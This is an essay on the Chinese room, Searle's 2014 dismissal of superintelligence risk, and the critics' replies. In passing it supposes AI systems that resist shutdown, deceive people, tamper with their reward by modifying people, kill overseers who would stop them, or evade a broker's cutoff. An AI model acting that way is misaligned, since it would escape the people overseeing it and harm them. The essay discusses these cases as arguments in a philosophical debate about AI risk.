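# Whether machines that only imitate human thought can be dangerous, and what separates a simulated decision from a genuine one

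## What does it mean to imitate thought, and what would make a machine a threat in its own right?

Computers can hold a conversation, steer a missile or sell shares, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether a machine that does such things thinks or only imitates thinking. That debate has led to another, over whether such a machine can itself be a threat. Some hold that a computer has no beliefs, desires or will, and that something without a will cannot threaten anybody, so any danger must come from the people who build and use it. Others reply that the danger lies in what the machine does, which can harm people whether or not it has a mind.

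The flash crash, a brief crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010, is a useful first case because the program involved was so simple. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to the summary in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they traced the trigger to one trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it already owned. The trader could have used a broker or managed the sale by hand, but it chose an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, citing a newspaper account, puts the sale at $4.1 billion and names the seller as the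 fund company Waddell & Reed. The sale took 20 minutes instead of the five hours usual for its size, and at its lowest point the Dow Jones index was nearly 990 points, or 9.1%, below its opening level.

Waddell & Reed disputed the blame in a statement that appeared in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The company said it was one of 250 firms trading the contract during the fall, and pointed out that the price had risen while it was selling. Whoever is right about the cause, the algorithm followed a simple rule. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it aimed to sell 9,000 in the next. A busier market therefore made it sell faster, even if panic was the reason for the trading. The program had no concept of a panic or a share, but its sales were real and bound real buyers. Yet hardly anyone would say that it *threatened* the market, and it is difficult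 to say what it lacked.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer only imitates thought comes from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) takes as its example the story-reading programs of Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Human readers infer that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could make such inferences too, because they contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the term *strong AI* for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and has a mind. *Weak AI* is the claim that the computer is a useful tool for studying minds, which Searle accepted. Neither term measures ability, so strong AI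 in this sense could be false even if a program outperformed every human at every task.

To test the strong claim, Searle imagines being locked in a room. He reads English but knows no Chinese, which looks like squiggles to him. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third batch with more rules. The rules tell him which characters to pass back in response to which, and he identifies every character by its shape alone. He does not know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and a set of questions, or that they call the slips he passes back answers and the rules a program. In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody reading the slips could tell them from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English,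 which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to them, although he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese.

The man has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he has understood nothing. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand. Searle later turned this into a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out in three premises and a conclusion:

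1. A program is purely formal. It works on symbols by their shape, which is to say by syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts mean something, which is to say they have semantics.
3. Syntax does not amount to meaning and cannot produce it unaided.
4. So no program, by itself, amounts to a mind or is enough to produce one.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which the room is meant to support. Critics have also attacked the step from programs to computers. A program does nothing until it runs on a computer, which is a physical machine with causes and effects of its own. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody could make a cake by following a recipe. The words "by itself" also matter, because Searle never held that machines cannot think. On his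 view, brains are machines, and another device with the same causal powers could think too. He denied that running the right program is enough for thought.

The most common objection, the *systems reply*, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols does. He is only one component, like a computer's processor. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which character means hamburger. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, replied in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle was looking for understanding at the wrong level. A person enjoys a pizza, he argued, but we shouldn't expect to find a part of the person that does the enjoying. Searle answered in the same exchange that the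 level doesn't matter, because neither the man nor the system has any way to attach a meaning to a symbol. In the *virtual mind reply*, other critics argue that the running program might create a second mind, distinct from the man and the room, and that the man's ignorance of Chinese would not be evidence against it.

Supporters of the *robot reply* concede that a computer shut in a room may never learn what a hamburger is, but they argue that a computer in a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, might learn as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle thinks this adds nothing, and imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he knows neither fact and sees only more squiggles. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped to develop the computational theory of mind,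 objected that a man in the head may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, which does not show that no link would do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a giant robot goes on a rampage and smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his notebooks, unaware of what the robot is doing. He is not guilty of the killing, because he is not the agent who did it. The example is meant to suggest that some other agent is at work in the robot. A follower of Searle could answer that the robot destroyed the city without any agent being involved.

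Another common reply is to imagine a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by having the man operate a huge arrangement of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse, and finds no understanding there either. At this stage the argument relies on an intuition about water pipes, since the man's own ignorance is no longer much evidence. Critics also often ask how we know that other people understand anything, if not from their behaviour. Searle considers that a separate problem, because he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

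### What the room is supposed to lack

Searle calls the missing ingredient *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain. The sentence "it is raining" is also about the rain, but only because speakers take it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality *derived*. Intentionality is *intrinsic* when it depends on no interpreter. On Searle's account, a computer has only derived intentionality. It prints a 4 when someone types in two plus two, but a person has to read the mark as a number. Dennett rejects the contrast and thinks all intentionality is derived, including ours, because crediting anything with beliefs is just using a good method of predicting it. Other philosophers think the right causal connection to the world is enough without any interpreter. For example, a photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of Turing even if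 everyone who looks at it takes him for somebody else.

In a later address, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle went further and argued that even syntax depends on an observer's interpretation. On his account, an ingenious enough observer could match the movements of molecules in a wall to the steps of a word processor. Critics answer that if the input had been different, a computer would have gone through the different steps its program specifies for that input, whereas a wall would not.

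*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to taste coffee. It is distinct from understanding, which was the subject of Searle's 1980 argument. Searle later described the argument as being about consciousness too, but the original thought experiment does not directly support that extension. Someone might hold that running a program can create understanding without any experience, or that a sophisticated robot might have the experiences of a dog but no grasp of language. The distinction matters in a discussion of danger because the capacities a machine would need to suffer may differ from those it would need to hurt someone.

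Searle relied most on the difference between simulating a thing and duplicating it. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire, however detailed, doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Searle saw no reason to expect simulated understanding to be any different, and thought that people made an exception for the mind only because they half believed it could be separated from the body.

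The fire example works because burning takes heat and fuel, and the model has neither. In other cases, the imitation does the real thing. A chess program makes real moves, and an opponent who ignores them will lose. An artificial heart pumps blood. One of Searle's critics, also writing in The New York Review of Books, agreed that a simulated stomach would not digest a pizza but added that a properly designed artificial stomach would. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised, and not on what they are made of. The two sides disagree about whether understanding depends only on organisation, as chess does, or also on material, as fire does.

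Dennett's letter calls what a running program can do once it is connected to sensors and machinery its *control powers*. Such a program can actually run an oil refinery or guide a nuclear missile, rather than simulate doing so. The technology is old. Since the 1980s, Tomahawk cruise missiles have carried a device that finds their position by matching camera images of the terrain, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of autonomous Russian weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Searle accepted much of Dennett's point. He allowed in his reply that a robot run by a contraption of beer cans could in principle match human behaviour exactly and have no mental states, much as a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed.

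### How a language model comes to act

The dispute now centres on language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function, with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Its developers set the numbers by running the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the fragments that actually came next get higher probabilities. Further training favours answers that people want or that complete a task. To write, the computer picks a fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. This process produces only text, so to make an agent, developers wrap an ordinary program around the model. The text given to the model then includes a list of tools, such as a web search, an email account or a command line, with the exact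 wording that calls each one. Whenever the model's output contains that wording, the program makes the call, so a command to delete a file deletes it. The program then adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer that ends the task or somebody halts it.

A language-model agent is like Searle's room, except that its slips of paper operate machinery. Schank's team wrote the scripts for its programs by hand, and the output could rarely surprise them. Nobody writes a language model's answers in advance, and its developers may learn what it will do in a given situation only by watching it.

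### Mind, capacity and authority

People who ask whether such an agent is a "real decision-maker" may mean any of three things. They may be asking whether it has a mind, meaning intrinsic intentionality, conscious experience or both. They may be asking whether it has *decision-making capacity*, the ability to select among options in a way that depends on their consequences or on reasons. Or they may be asking whether it has *decision-making authority*, a position, given by people or institutions, in which its output takes effect as a decision.

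A mind, capacity and authority often occur separately. A child who inherits a throne has a mind and a great deal of authority, but not much capacity. A chess program on a phone has capacity at chess but no authority over anything. The sell algorithm of 2010 had authority, because its orders went to market as its owner's orders, but almost no capacity, because the price it was getting didn't affect what it did next.

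Autonomous weapons show the difference between what a machine can do and what people allow it to do. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target itself but relied on a map that people had drawn. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computing module from the wreckage, with the object-recognition software still readable. We can ask how well such software tells objects apart, and who allowed it to act on the result, without deciding whether it has a mind.

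Arguments go wrong when they treat a conclusion about a machine's mind, its choices or its office as a conclusion about one of the others. Proving that computers have no minds would not by itself prove that they choose badly, or that they cannot choose in the sense that matters for safety. A machine also doesn't hold any office just because it chooses well. Further argument might connect the three, and several philosophers think it does.

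### Accident, misuse and distinctive threat

In an *accident*, such as a bridge collapse, a thing does harm that nobody selected, through a fault or an unforeseen circumstance. In *misuse*, such as a rifle shooting, a person selects the harm and uses the thing to cause it. Neither the bridge nor the rifle is a threat in its own right, and if computers were dangerous only in these two ways, their danger would need no special explanation. A *distinctive threat* is harm that arises from a machine's own selection of means or ends and that can adapt to attempts to stop it.

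By this test the sell algorithm was at most an accident. It applied a fixed rule and had no way to resist if its owner cancelled the order. A missile that somebody aims at a city is a case of use or misuse, however sophisticated its guidance. Some weapons are harder to classify. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN describe Russian drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with the operator. Cutting the link doesn't stop them, but people designed them to keep going and people launched them. A clear case of a machine that is a threat in its own right would be a trading program that is instructed to make a profit and, when its broker cuts it off, opens an account with another broker, although nobody told it to or foresaw that it would.

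Whether a machine is a threat in its own right depends largely on what makes a selection its own. On a weak reading, a selection is the machine's own when the choice among alternatives happens in its processing and no person specified that choice beforehand. Philosophers with stricter accounts of agency require more, such as consciousness or goals the machine has set for itself, and on the strictest of those accounts the trading program selected nothing. The weak reading at least lets both sides describe the same events before arguing over what to call them.

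The disputed questions concern different things. Whether the Chinese room makes a mindless machine harmless, as Searle argued of superintelligent computers in 2014, is a question about mind. Whether a machine that understands nothing must eventually fail at difficult tasks, and what separates a genuine decision from a simulated one, are questions about the link from mind to capacity. How much agency a machine would need before it sought power is mainly a question about capacity. So is the danger from a machine that is only playing a role, since any file it deletes in character is really deleted. Whether a machine is dangerous only if someone first puts it in charge is a question about authority. Machines that pass for people are harder to classify, because they do harm through what their victims believe and may need very little mind, capacity or authority of their own.

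## Does the Chinese room argument show that a mindless machine is no danger by itself?

Searle thought it did. His October 2014 review in The New York Review of Books, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, covered books including *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that machines may one day surpass people in almost every intellectual skill, and that such a machine could wipe out humanity while pursuing a goal that sounds harmless. In his favourite example, people build a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It predicts that they will try to stop it before it has turned everything into paperclips, so it kills them. Searle replied that computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves" was "not a real danger", because such machines would literally have no motivation, autonomy or agency.

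### The argument of the 2014 review

Rob Bensinger quotes the main passages in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Searle did not number his steps, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. Running a program is not enough to make a computer conscious.
2. Without consciousness, a computer has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
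3. Only a machine with real motives could set out on its own to destroy us.
4. So no computer, however intelligent, will set out on its own to destroy us.

Searle supported the first premise with his claim that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes a passage in which he adds that "computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and that only such a person literally computes. The blogger calls this a quibble about words and imagines a machine that itself joins the argument, perhaps even agreeing that it is all syntax and no semantics.

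Searle supported the second premise with chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was not conscious of anything, so on Searle's view it did not literally play chess. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018) suggests that Searle might also argue that human motivation ultimately comes from feelings such as hunger.

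Both premises have critics. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, Forumite (2022) asked readers of an online forum about the review, and one answered that Searle had compared human thought with a laptop's spell-checker and then drawn a conclusion about every possible computer. Pietarinen, in *What your computer still can't know*, defends Searle against an attempted refutation by Selmer Bringsjord. Even if we grant Searle that no computer is conscious and that nothing without consciousness has real motives, his conclusion still needs the third premise.

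Searle's conclusion also allows for mindless machines that kill. He said he could easily imagine robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". Such a robot would have to tell people from furniture, follow them when they ran and aim accurately, so Searle evidently believed that a machine could do all this without a mind. He denied only that the project of killing could start with the machine. He accepted that people might misuse mindless machines on an enormous scale, but thought a mindless machine could never be a distinctive threat.

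Searle's reassurance did not apply to every machine that people might build, because he held that a device with the causal powers of a living brain could think. Such a machine could have real motives, including bad ones.

### If the behaviour is the same

Searle accepted that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious. But if the worry is about a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real".

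This answer depends on an ambiguity in "set out to destroy us". The phrase can mean acting out of hatred or with a conscious intention to kill. In that sense, the third premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that no computer will ever kill us out of malice. The phrase can also mean that a machine's own processing arrives at a plan that would kill us and the machine carries it out although nobody told it to, which is what Bostrom fears. If Searle meant to rule that out, he needed a reason to think that only a conscious being could arrive at such a plan, and the first two premises do not provide one.

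Searle's own concessions in 1982 make it hard to find a reason why a mindless machine would be no danger by itself. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett reported that Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate the control powers of a human brain, and so control a human body in everything it does. Searle did not withdraw this admission in his printed reply, which discussed a mindless robot made of beer cans.

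Suppose a woman decides to poison a city's water supply. She plans for months, buys what she needs, lies to the police when they become suspicious, and one night opens a valve. Searle has to allow that a mindless robot could do all of this. It could even arrive at the plan without instructions, as she did, because forming new plans is one of the things a human brain enables a body to do. The robot would feel no malice, but the poison would work equally well, so the victims would have little reason to care whether the poisoner had a mind.

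Searle might answer that a real computer would not behave like the woman, because without consciousness it would never come up with the plan. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what computers can do, and he would need evidence from engineering or brain research to support it. The Chinese room argument assumes perfect performance, so it gives no reason to expect a mindless machine to fall short.

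Dennett made a similar point in his letter. If the brain has causal powers beyond its control powers, he asked, where do their physical effects appear, and what do they do? Searle replied that these powers are not mysterious. Brain processes cause conscious states, which are features of the brain in the way that liquidity is a feature of water. This fairly answers the charge that he believed in a non-physical substance, but it includes no example of behaviour that requires consciousness, and his own beer-can robot implies that no behaviour does.

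### Could consciousness still make a difference?

The beer-can robot was possible only in principle, and no one is building an exact copy of a human brain, so we still do not know whether an ordinary computer could plan as well as a person without being conscious. Bensinger concedes this in MIRI's reply. He writes that we cannot be sure future software will manage without consciousness, because we do not know what problem it evolved to solve in humans. Vinding goes further in *Consciousness*, arguing that if we define a superintelligence as outdoing the best human brains in practically every field, we cannot leave open whether it is conscious.

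Suppose that high-level planning does require consciousness. If computers never become conscious, they will never plan well enough to threaten us. That would be good news, but only because they would be incompetent. Dennett's argument that a real thinker has to work fast is also about competence. If some future computer does plan that well, it will be conscious, its motives could be real, and Searle's argument would not apply to it. Neither case gives us what Searle promised, a machine that is superintelligent but harmless because it has no mind.

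The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives a different reason to think consciousness matters for safety. In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, Hoel (2026) proposes designing AI systems so that, as far as possible, no theory of consciousness could count them as conscious. Hoel argues that a system with good grounds to believe it was not conscious would have no selfish reason to resist being shut down. It would also be less likely to conclude that its own welfare outweighed humanity's, a conclusion that some versions of utilitarianism might otherwise support.

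The proposal, however, depends on the system's *belief* that it is not conscious. A conscious machine that wrongly believed this might comply just as readily, and a mindless machine with no view on the matter would show none of the benefits. Hoel accepts the second point, saying that today's systems may already lack consciousness but that the benefits will not appear without proof that they do. Hoel also allows that a system of this kind might resist shutdown for the greater good, deceive people or exploit flaws in its training. Searle could not easily adopt the proposal, because he held that a machine without consciousness has no beliefs, and Hoel relies on such a machine being guided by one.

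### Häggström's z-desires

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes his case without disputing how Searle uses words such as "belief" and "desire". He starts from Searle's 1982 admission and imagines a person and a computer duplicate of that person. The person can form a new belief, such as that Manchester United will win the league, or a new desire, such as to wipe out humanity. If the duplicate behaves in the same way, some structure in its computation must play the same role as the person's belief or desire. Häggström calls these structures *z-beliefs* and *z-desires*. The z stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that acts like a person but experiences nothing, a usage he takes from a 1994 paper by the philosopher Todd Moody. Searle must either accept that the duplicate can form new z-desires, just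 as the person forms new desires, or take back his admission.

Since copying a whole brain is a remote prospect, Häggström turns to chess programs, which already play far better than any human. A typical program looks several moves ahead along many possible lines of play and gives a score to the position at the end of each. In a simple version the score is a weighted sum,

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

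where each f measures some feature of the position, such as the difference in pawns, and each w is a number saying how much that feature counts. Programmers do not have to choose the weights themselves. They can let the program play a great many fast games against versions of itself and keep the weights that win more often.

Häggström's example is a tendency to double the rooks, or place both on the same file (column) of the board. Suppose one feature equals 1 when both rooks stand on the c-file alongside a certain arrangement of pawns, and 0 otherwise, and its weight starts at zero. Versions with a positive weight win slightly more games, so the tuning raises it, say to 0.3 on a scale where a pawn is worth 1. The program will then give up other advantages worth up to 0.3 of a pawn to get its rooks onto the c-file, though nobody instructed it to. In a real program, the same tendency might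 arise, also without instruction, from many weights acting together, none of them specifically about rooks.

Searle can insist that the chess program only z-desires to put its rooks on the c-file and is only z-playing, but an opponent should still expect the rooks to arrive there. Häggström writes that "the z prefix is utterly inconsequential" and applies the same reasoning to the paperclip machine. He asks why a superintelligent program couldn't form a z-desire to be rid of humanity if today's programs can form an unsupervised z-desire about rooks.

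The chess example works as a reply to Searle, who had said that such a thing could not happen because machines lack real desires. The chess program has no real desires either, and it still acquired a preference that nobody gave it. The example proves much less about what superintelligent machines would do. People gave the program its overall goal, which was to win, and it can only make legal moves on a board. A machine would need some representation of people and of what they might do before it could treat them as obstacles.

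In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) argues that some existing programs affect people in ways their makers did not plan. He describes the algorithms that choose what users see on social media, which developers typically design to maximise the chance of a click. Showing people things they like raises that chance, but Russell argues that changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict raises it more. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so moving users towards the extremes increases clicks. If this account is right, these algorithms have changed people's political opinions without understanding what politics is.

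### What Bostrom and Russell actually feared

Bostrom does not predict in *Superintelligence* that computers will become malicious, though Searle wrote as if he did. Bostrom had also already addressed Searle's objection in the book. Bensinger points out that Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on conscious experience. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that he makes no assumption about whether such a machine could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he thinks it could, but he considers the question irrelevant to the book. Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

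According to Bensinger, Bostrom is worried about machines' ability to plan and to reason scientifically. Planning here means generating possible sequences of actions and preferring those that rank higher by some standard, and scientific reasoning means making and testing predictive models. Developers have commercial reasons to improve both abilities, whether or not anything conscious results. Bensinger gives the example of being trapped on a life-sized chessboard while Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and you would not much care whether it met Searle's definition of a chess player.

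Bensinger's real-world example is weaker. In 2012, faulty code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. This shows that mindless software can do great damage, which Searle never denied. But it was an accident, and nothing in Bensinger's account suggests that the software found new ways to reach a goal or worked around attempts to stop it.

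Russell had made the same point about motives in a reply to sceptics that Bensinger quotes. The main concern, he wrote, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well the machine's actions can be expected to serve the objective its human designer gave it, and the danger is that this objective leaves out something people care about. He argued that a system that controls n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and controls the rate of production, the cost and the temperature of the river beside the plant, but its objective covers only production and cost. If every extra degree in the river permits slightly more production, the program will, without any ill will towards the fish, heat the river as far as the equipment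 allows.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. This definition does not refer to experience. So if an engineer studies a program's code and correctly works out that it will carry out a plan fatal to humanity, learning that the program is also conscious gives the engineer no reason to revise the forecast. Bensinger agrees that discovering consciousness in the machine need not alter its likely effects on us, though it would oblige us to consider the machine's own welfare. He observes that hikers can take sensible precautions against bears without settling whether bears are conscious.

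Russell did not expect conscious machines, either. The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014) reports him saying that nobody he knew in AI was seriously trying to build one, because nobody knew how. If someone gave him a trillion dollars for the job, he said, he would give it back. Russell and Searle, whose review appeared the same year, agreed that conscious computers were not on the way but drew opposite conclusions about the danger.

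The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied more bluntly within weeks. Searle had written that inner mental processes matter and external behaviour does not, and Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answers that he "has this backwards". Hibbard's use of the quotation is a little unfair, because Searle was describing how to build an artificial brain, and for that purpose the inner processes do matter most. But Hibbard is right that danger depends on behaviour. He lists several risks that involve no malice, including machines that delude themselves about what they observe and machines that tamper with the source of their reward. For example, if a machine's reward depends on people being pleased with it, modifying the people may be the easiest way to get the reward.

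Luciano Floridi, who wrote the other book Searle reviewed, agreed with Searle that computers cannot think, but thought Searle had missed what was important. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he described computers as "no cleverer than a toaster", but said the pressing question was what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve. Roads, offices and shops now suit machines so well that software can replace people without understanding anything. Searle's published reply discussed whether information can exist without conscious minds and did not address this point.

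### The best defence of Searle

A defender could first give up the large claim and keep a smaller one, that if the first two premises are true, no computer will ever hate us. One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues that living things care what happens to them because life tends to sustain itself, but a computer cares about nothing, so computers are not dangerous in the way that snakes and hired killers are. A defender can accept all of Häggström's chess example and still say that this is worth knowing.

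The more interesting defence is that a desire helps us predict behaviour in new circumstances only if the desire is real. A man who is desperate to win a chess tournament might study all night, or he might bribe his opponent. We can guess at such things because his desire to win is a real state that combines with everything else he believes. According to this defence, when we say that a chess program "wants" to win, we are only summarising how it has moved its pieces. People who tell the paperclip story start with a machine that is good at making paperclips, call this a desire, and then predict what a being with that desire would do in a situation no machine has ever been in. They have no basis for that prediction if the desire was only a figure of speech.

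There is some evidence that psychological descriptions of machines can fail in this way. J. Mark Bishop, who accepts the Chinese room argument, cites research on image-recognition networks in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. Changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make a network misidentify it, and the same changes could fool another network trained on different pictures. Anyone who assumed that the network "knows what a cat looks like" would have predicted the wrong answer. Hoel similarly complains that surprising claims in recent work about what language models can do often fail to hold up when newer models replace the ones researchers tested.

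Dennett's account of belief contains the best answer to this defence. His method, the *intentional stance*, is to treat a thing as if it had the beliefs and desires that would make sense in its position, and to predict that it will do whatever would be rational given them. In a footnote to their 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle objected that this leaves no real mental states, because ascribing a belief to someone becomes merely a matter of adopting a stance towards them. His objection is about what beliefs are, and the method could still give correct predictions even if he were right.

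Assuming that a chess program wants to win lets us predict its moves even in new positions. Suppose you leave your queen undefended in a position that has never occurred in any game. Someone who knows the rules and makes this assumption will predict that the program takes the queen, and will almost always be right. A summary of the program's past moves could not have produced that prediction, because there are no past moves from this position. The prediction succeeds because the program contains a mechanism that compares the outcomes of different moves and picks the one with the highest score. That mechanism works in new positions too, whether we call the result a desire or a z-desire.

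The same mechanism explains why the program never bribes anyone. It searches only through legal chess moves, and bribery is not one of them. Its lack of consciousness has nothing to do with it. If its designers gave it an email account and a budget, and it compared the outcomes of everything it could do with them in the same way, a bribe would be one more option to score. How far we can trust such a prediction depends on what the machine can represent and which actions it can compare. The image networks are a reason to test these predictions, and Hoel's complaint may be a reason to repeat the tests on each new model.

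If the defence is right that we cannot predict from a machine's "desire" to make paperclips that it will harm people in a new situation, we also cannot predict from its "desire" to be helpful that it won't. Conscious Entities doubts the paperclip story but notes that learning systems already tend to find cheats that nobody foresaw, and asks whether a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road. The problem doesn't depend on the car wanting anything, because its designers would be relying on its behaviour in situations they had never tested.

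### What remains of his case

Searle can fairly claim that a mindless machine bears us no ill will, which counts against the film plot in which a computer wakes up, resents its makers and rebels. Russell rejects that plot too. The NZ Herald reports that he regards machine consciousness as a red herring and expects the threat to come from a competent machine that pursues a fixed objective and ignores everything else people value. If Searle is right about minds, it would also make no sense to blame or punish the machine for what it did, and we should instead hold responsible the people who built it and put it to work. Ned O'Gorman, who is broadly sympathetic to Searle in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), thinks that our habit of treating computers as agents is already a greater danger than any future machine with a real mind.

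Searle's argument also raises a fair question for those who predict disaster, which Bishop puts this way: if a robot cannot form its own goals, on what basis would it set out to subjugate mankind, unless an engineer had programmed it to? A mindless machine has no pride or resentment, so the answer has to explain how a machine with an ordinary objective would come to select harmful means. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give reason to seek the same resources and protections, is an attempt at such an explanation, and whether it succeeds does not depend on the Chinese room argument.

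Bishop's position shows that Searle's premises give little assurance of safety. He believes that computers lack consciousness, understanding and goals of their own, and he expects people working with computers always to outperform computers working alone. He still thinks the physicist Stephen Hawking was right to warn of a danger to human existence. Bishop fears "artificial stupidity", especially in weapons that can open fire without human approval and may react to one another faster than people can intervene. He gives a comic example from April 2011, when two automatic pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies to $23,698,655.93. His serious example is the border between the two Koreas, where South Korea installed robots armed with machine guns in 2010. People in a nearby command centre operated them, but Bishop imagines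 North Korea responding with its own robots, both sides giving the machines more control, and a small incursion growing into a nuclear war that neither government had chosen.

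## Does a lack of understanding limit what a machine can do, and does competence prove understanding?

Searle's room never gives a bad answer, so the Chinese room argument doesn't show that a machine without understanding would be harmless. To show that, one would also have to argue that such a machine will eventually fail at the tasks that would make it dangerous. Several writers have defended versions of this claim. Unlike the Chinese room argument, it is a prediction about what machines can do, so we can compare it with what they have done since.

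### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. They treat meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with what a speaker might use it to communicate. For "Open the window!", what the speaker communicates concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker is using it to communicate. A program that receives only text gets the expressions but not the things they are about, so it has nothing to learn the pairing from, and more text does not help.

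Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a friendly reply only has to fit what came before. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same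 problem.

The octopus and the man in Searle's room both handle symbols they do not understand. Searle assumed that the man's answers could be perfect, whereas Bender and Koller think a sensitive enough test would expose any system trained only on text. If they are right, nobody could build the Chinese room just by feeding a computer Chinese books. If Searle's room is possible, something can give good answers without understanding them, so the octopus's lack of understanding cannot be the whole reason it fails. We can accept both stories only if the understanding comes from somewhere else, such as the people who wrote the room's rules.

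The argument also covers fewer machines than it may seem to. Bender and Koller accept that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, could supply part of the link to meaning that text alone lacks. They say that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run one, but they concede that collections of code often include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of feedback when they train models and when they let agents run programs.

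A current chatbot will give sensible advice about using sticks to fend off a bear. Either it has learned some meaning, or the advice did not require any. Bender and Koller allowed for the second possibility when they discussed translation programs trained on unpaired texts in two languages. If these ever became as accurate as programs trained on paired translations, they wrote, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. That position is consistent, but someone who adopts it whenever a machine succeeds is no longer predicting that machines will fail. Failure would not make machines safe either, since A trusted the octopus and was eaten by the bear.

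### Arguments from mathematics and biology

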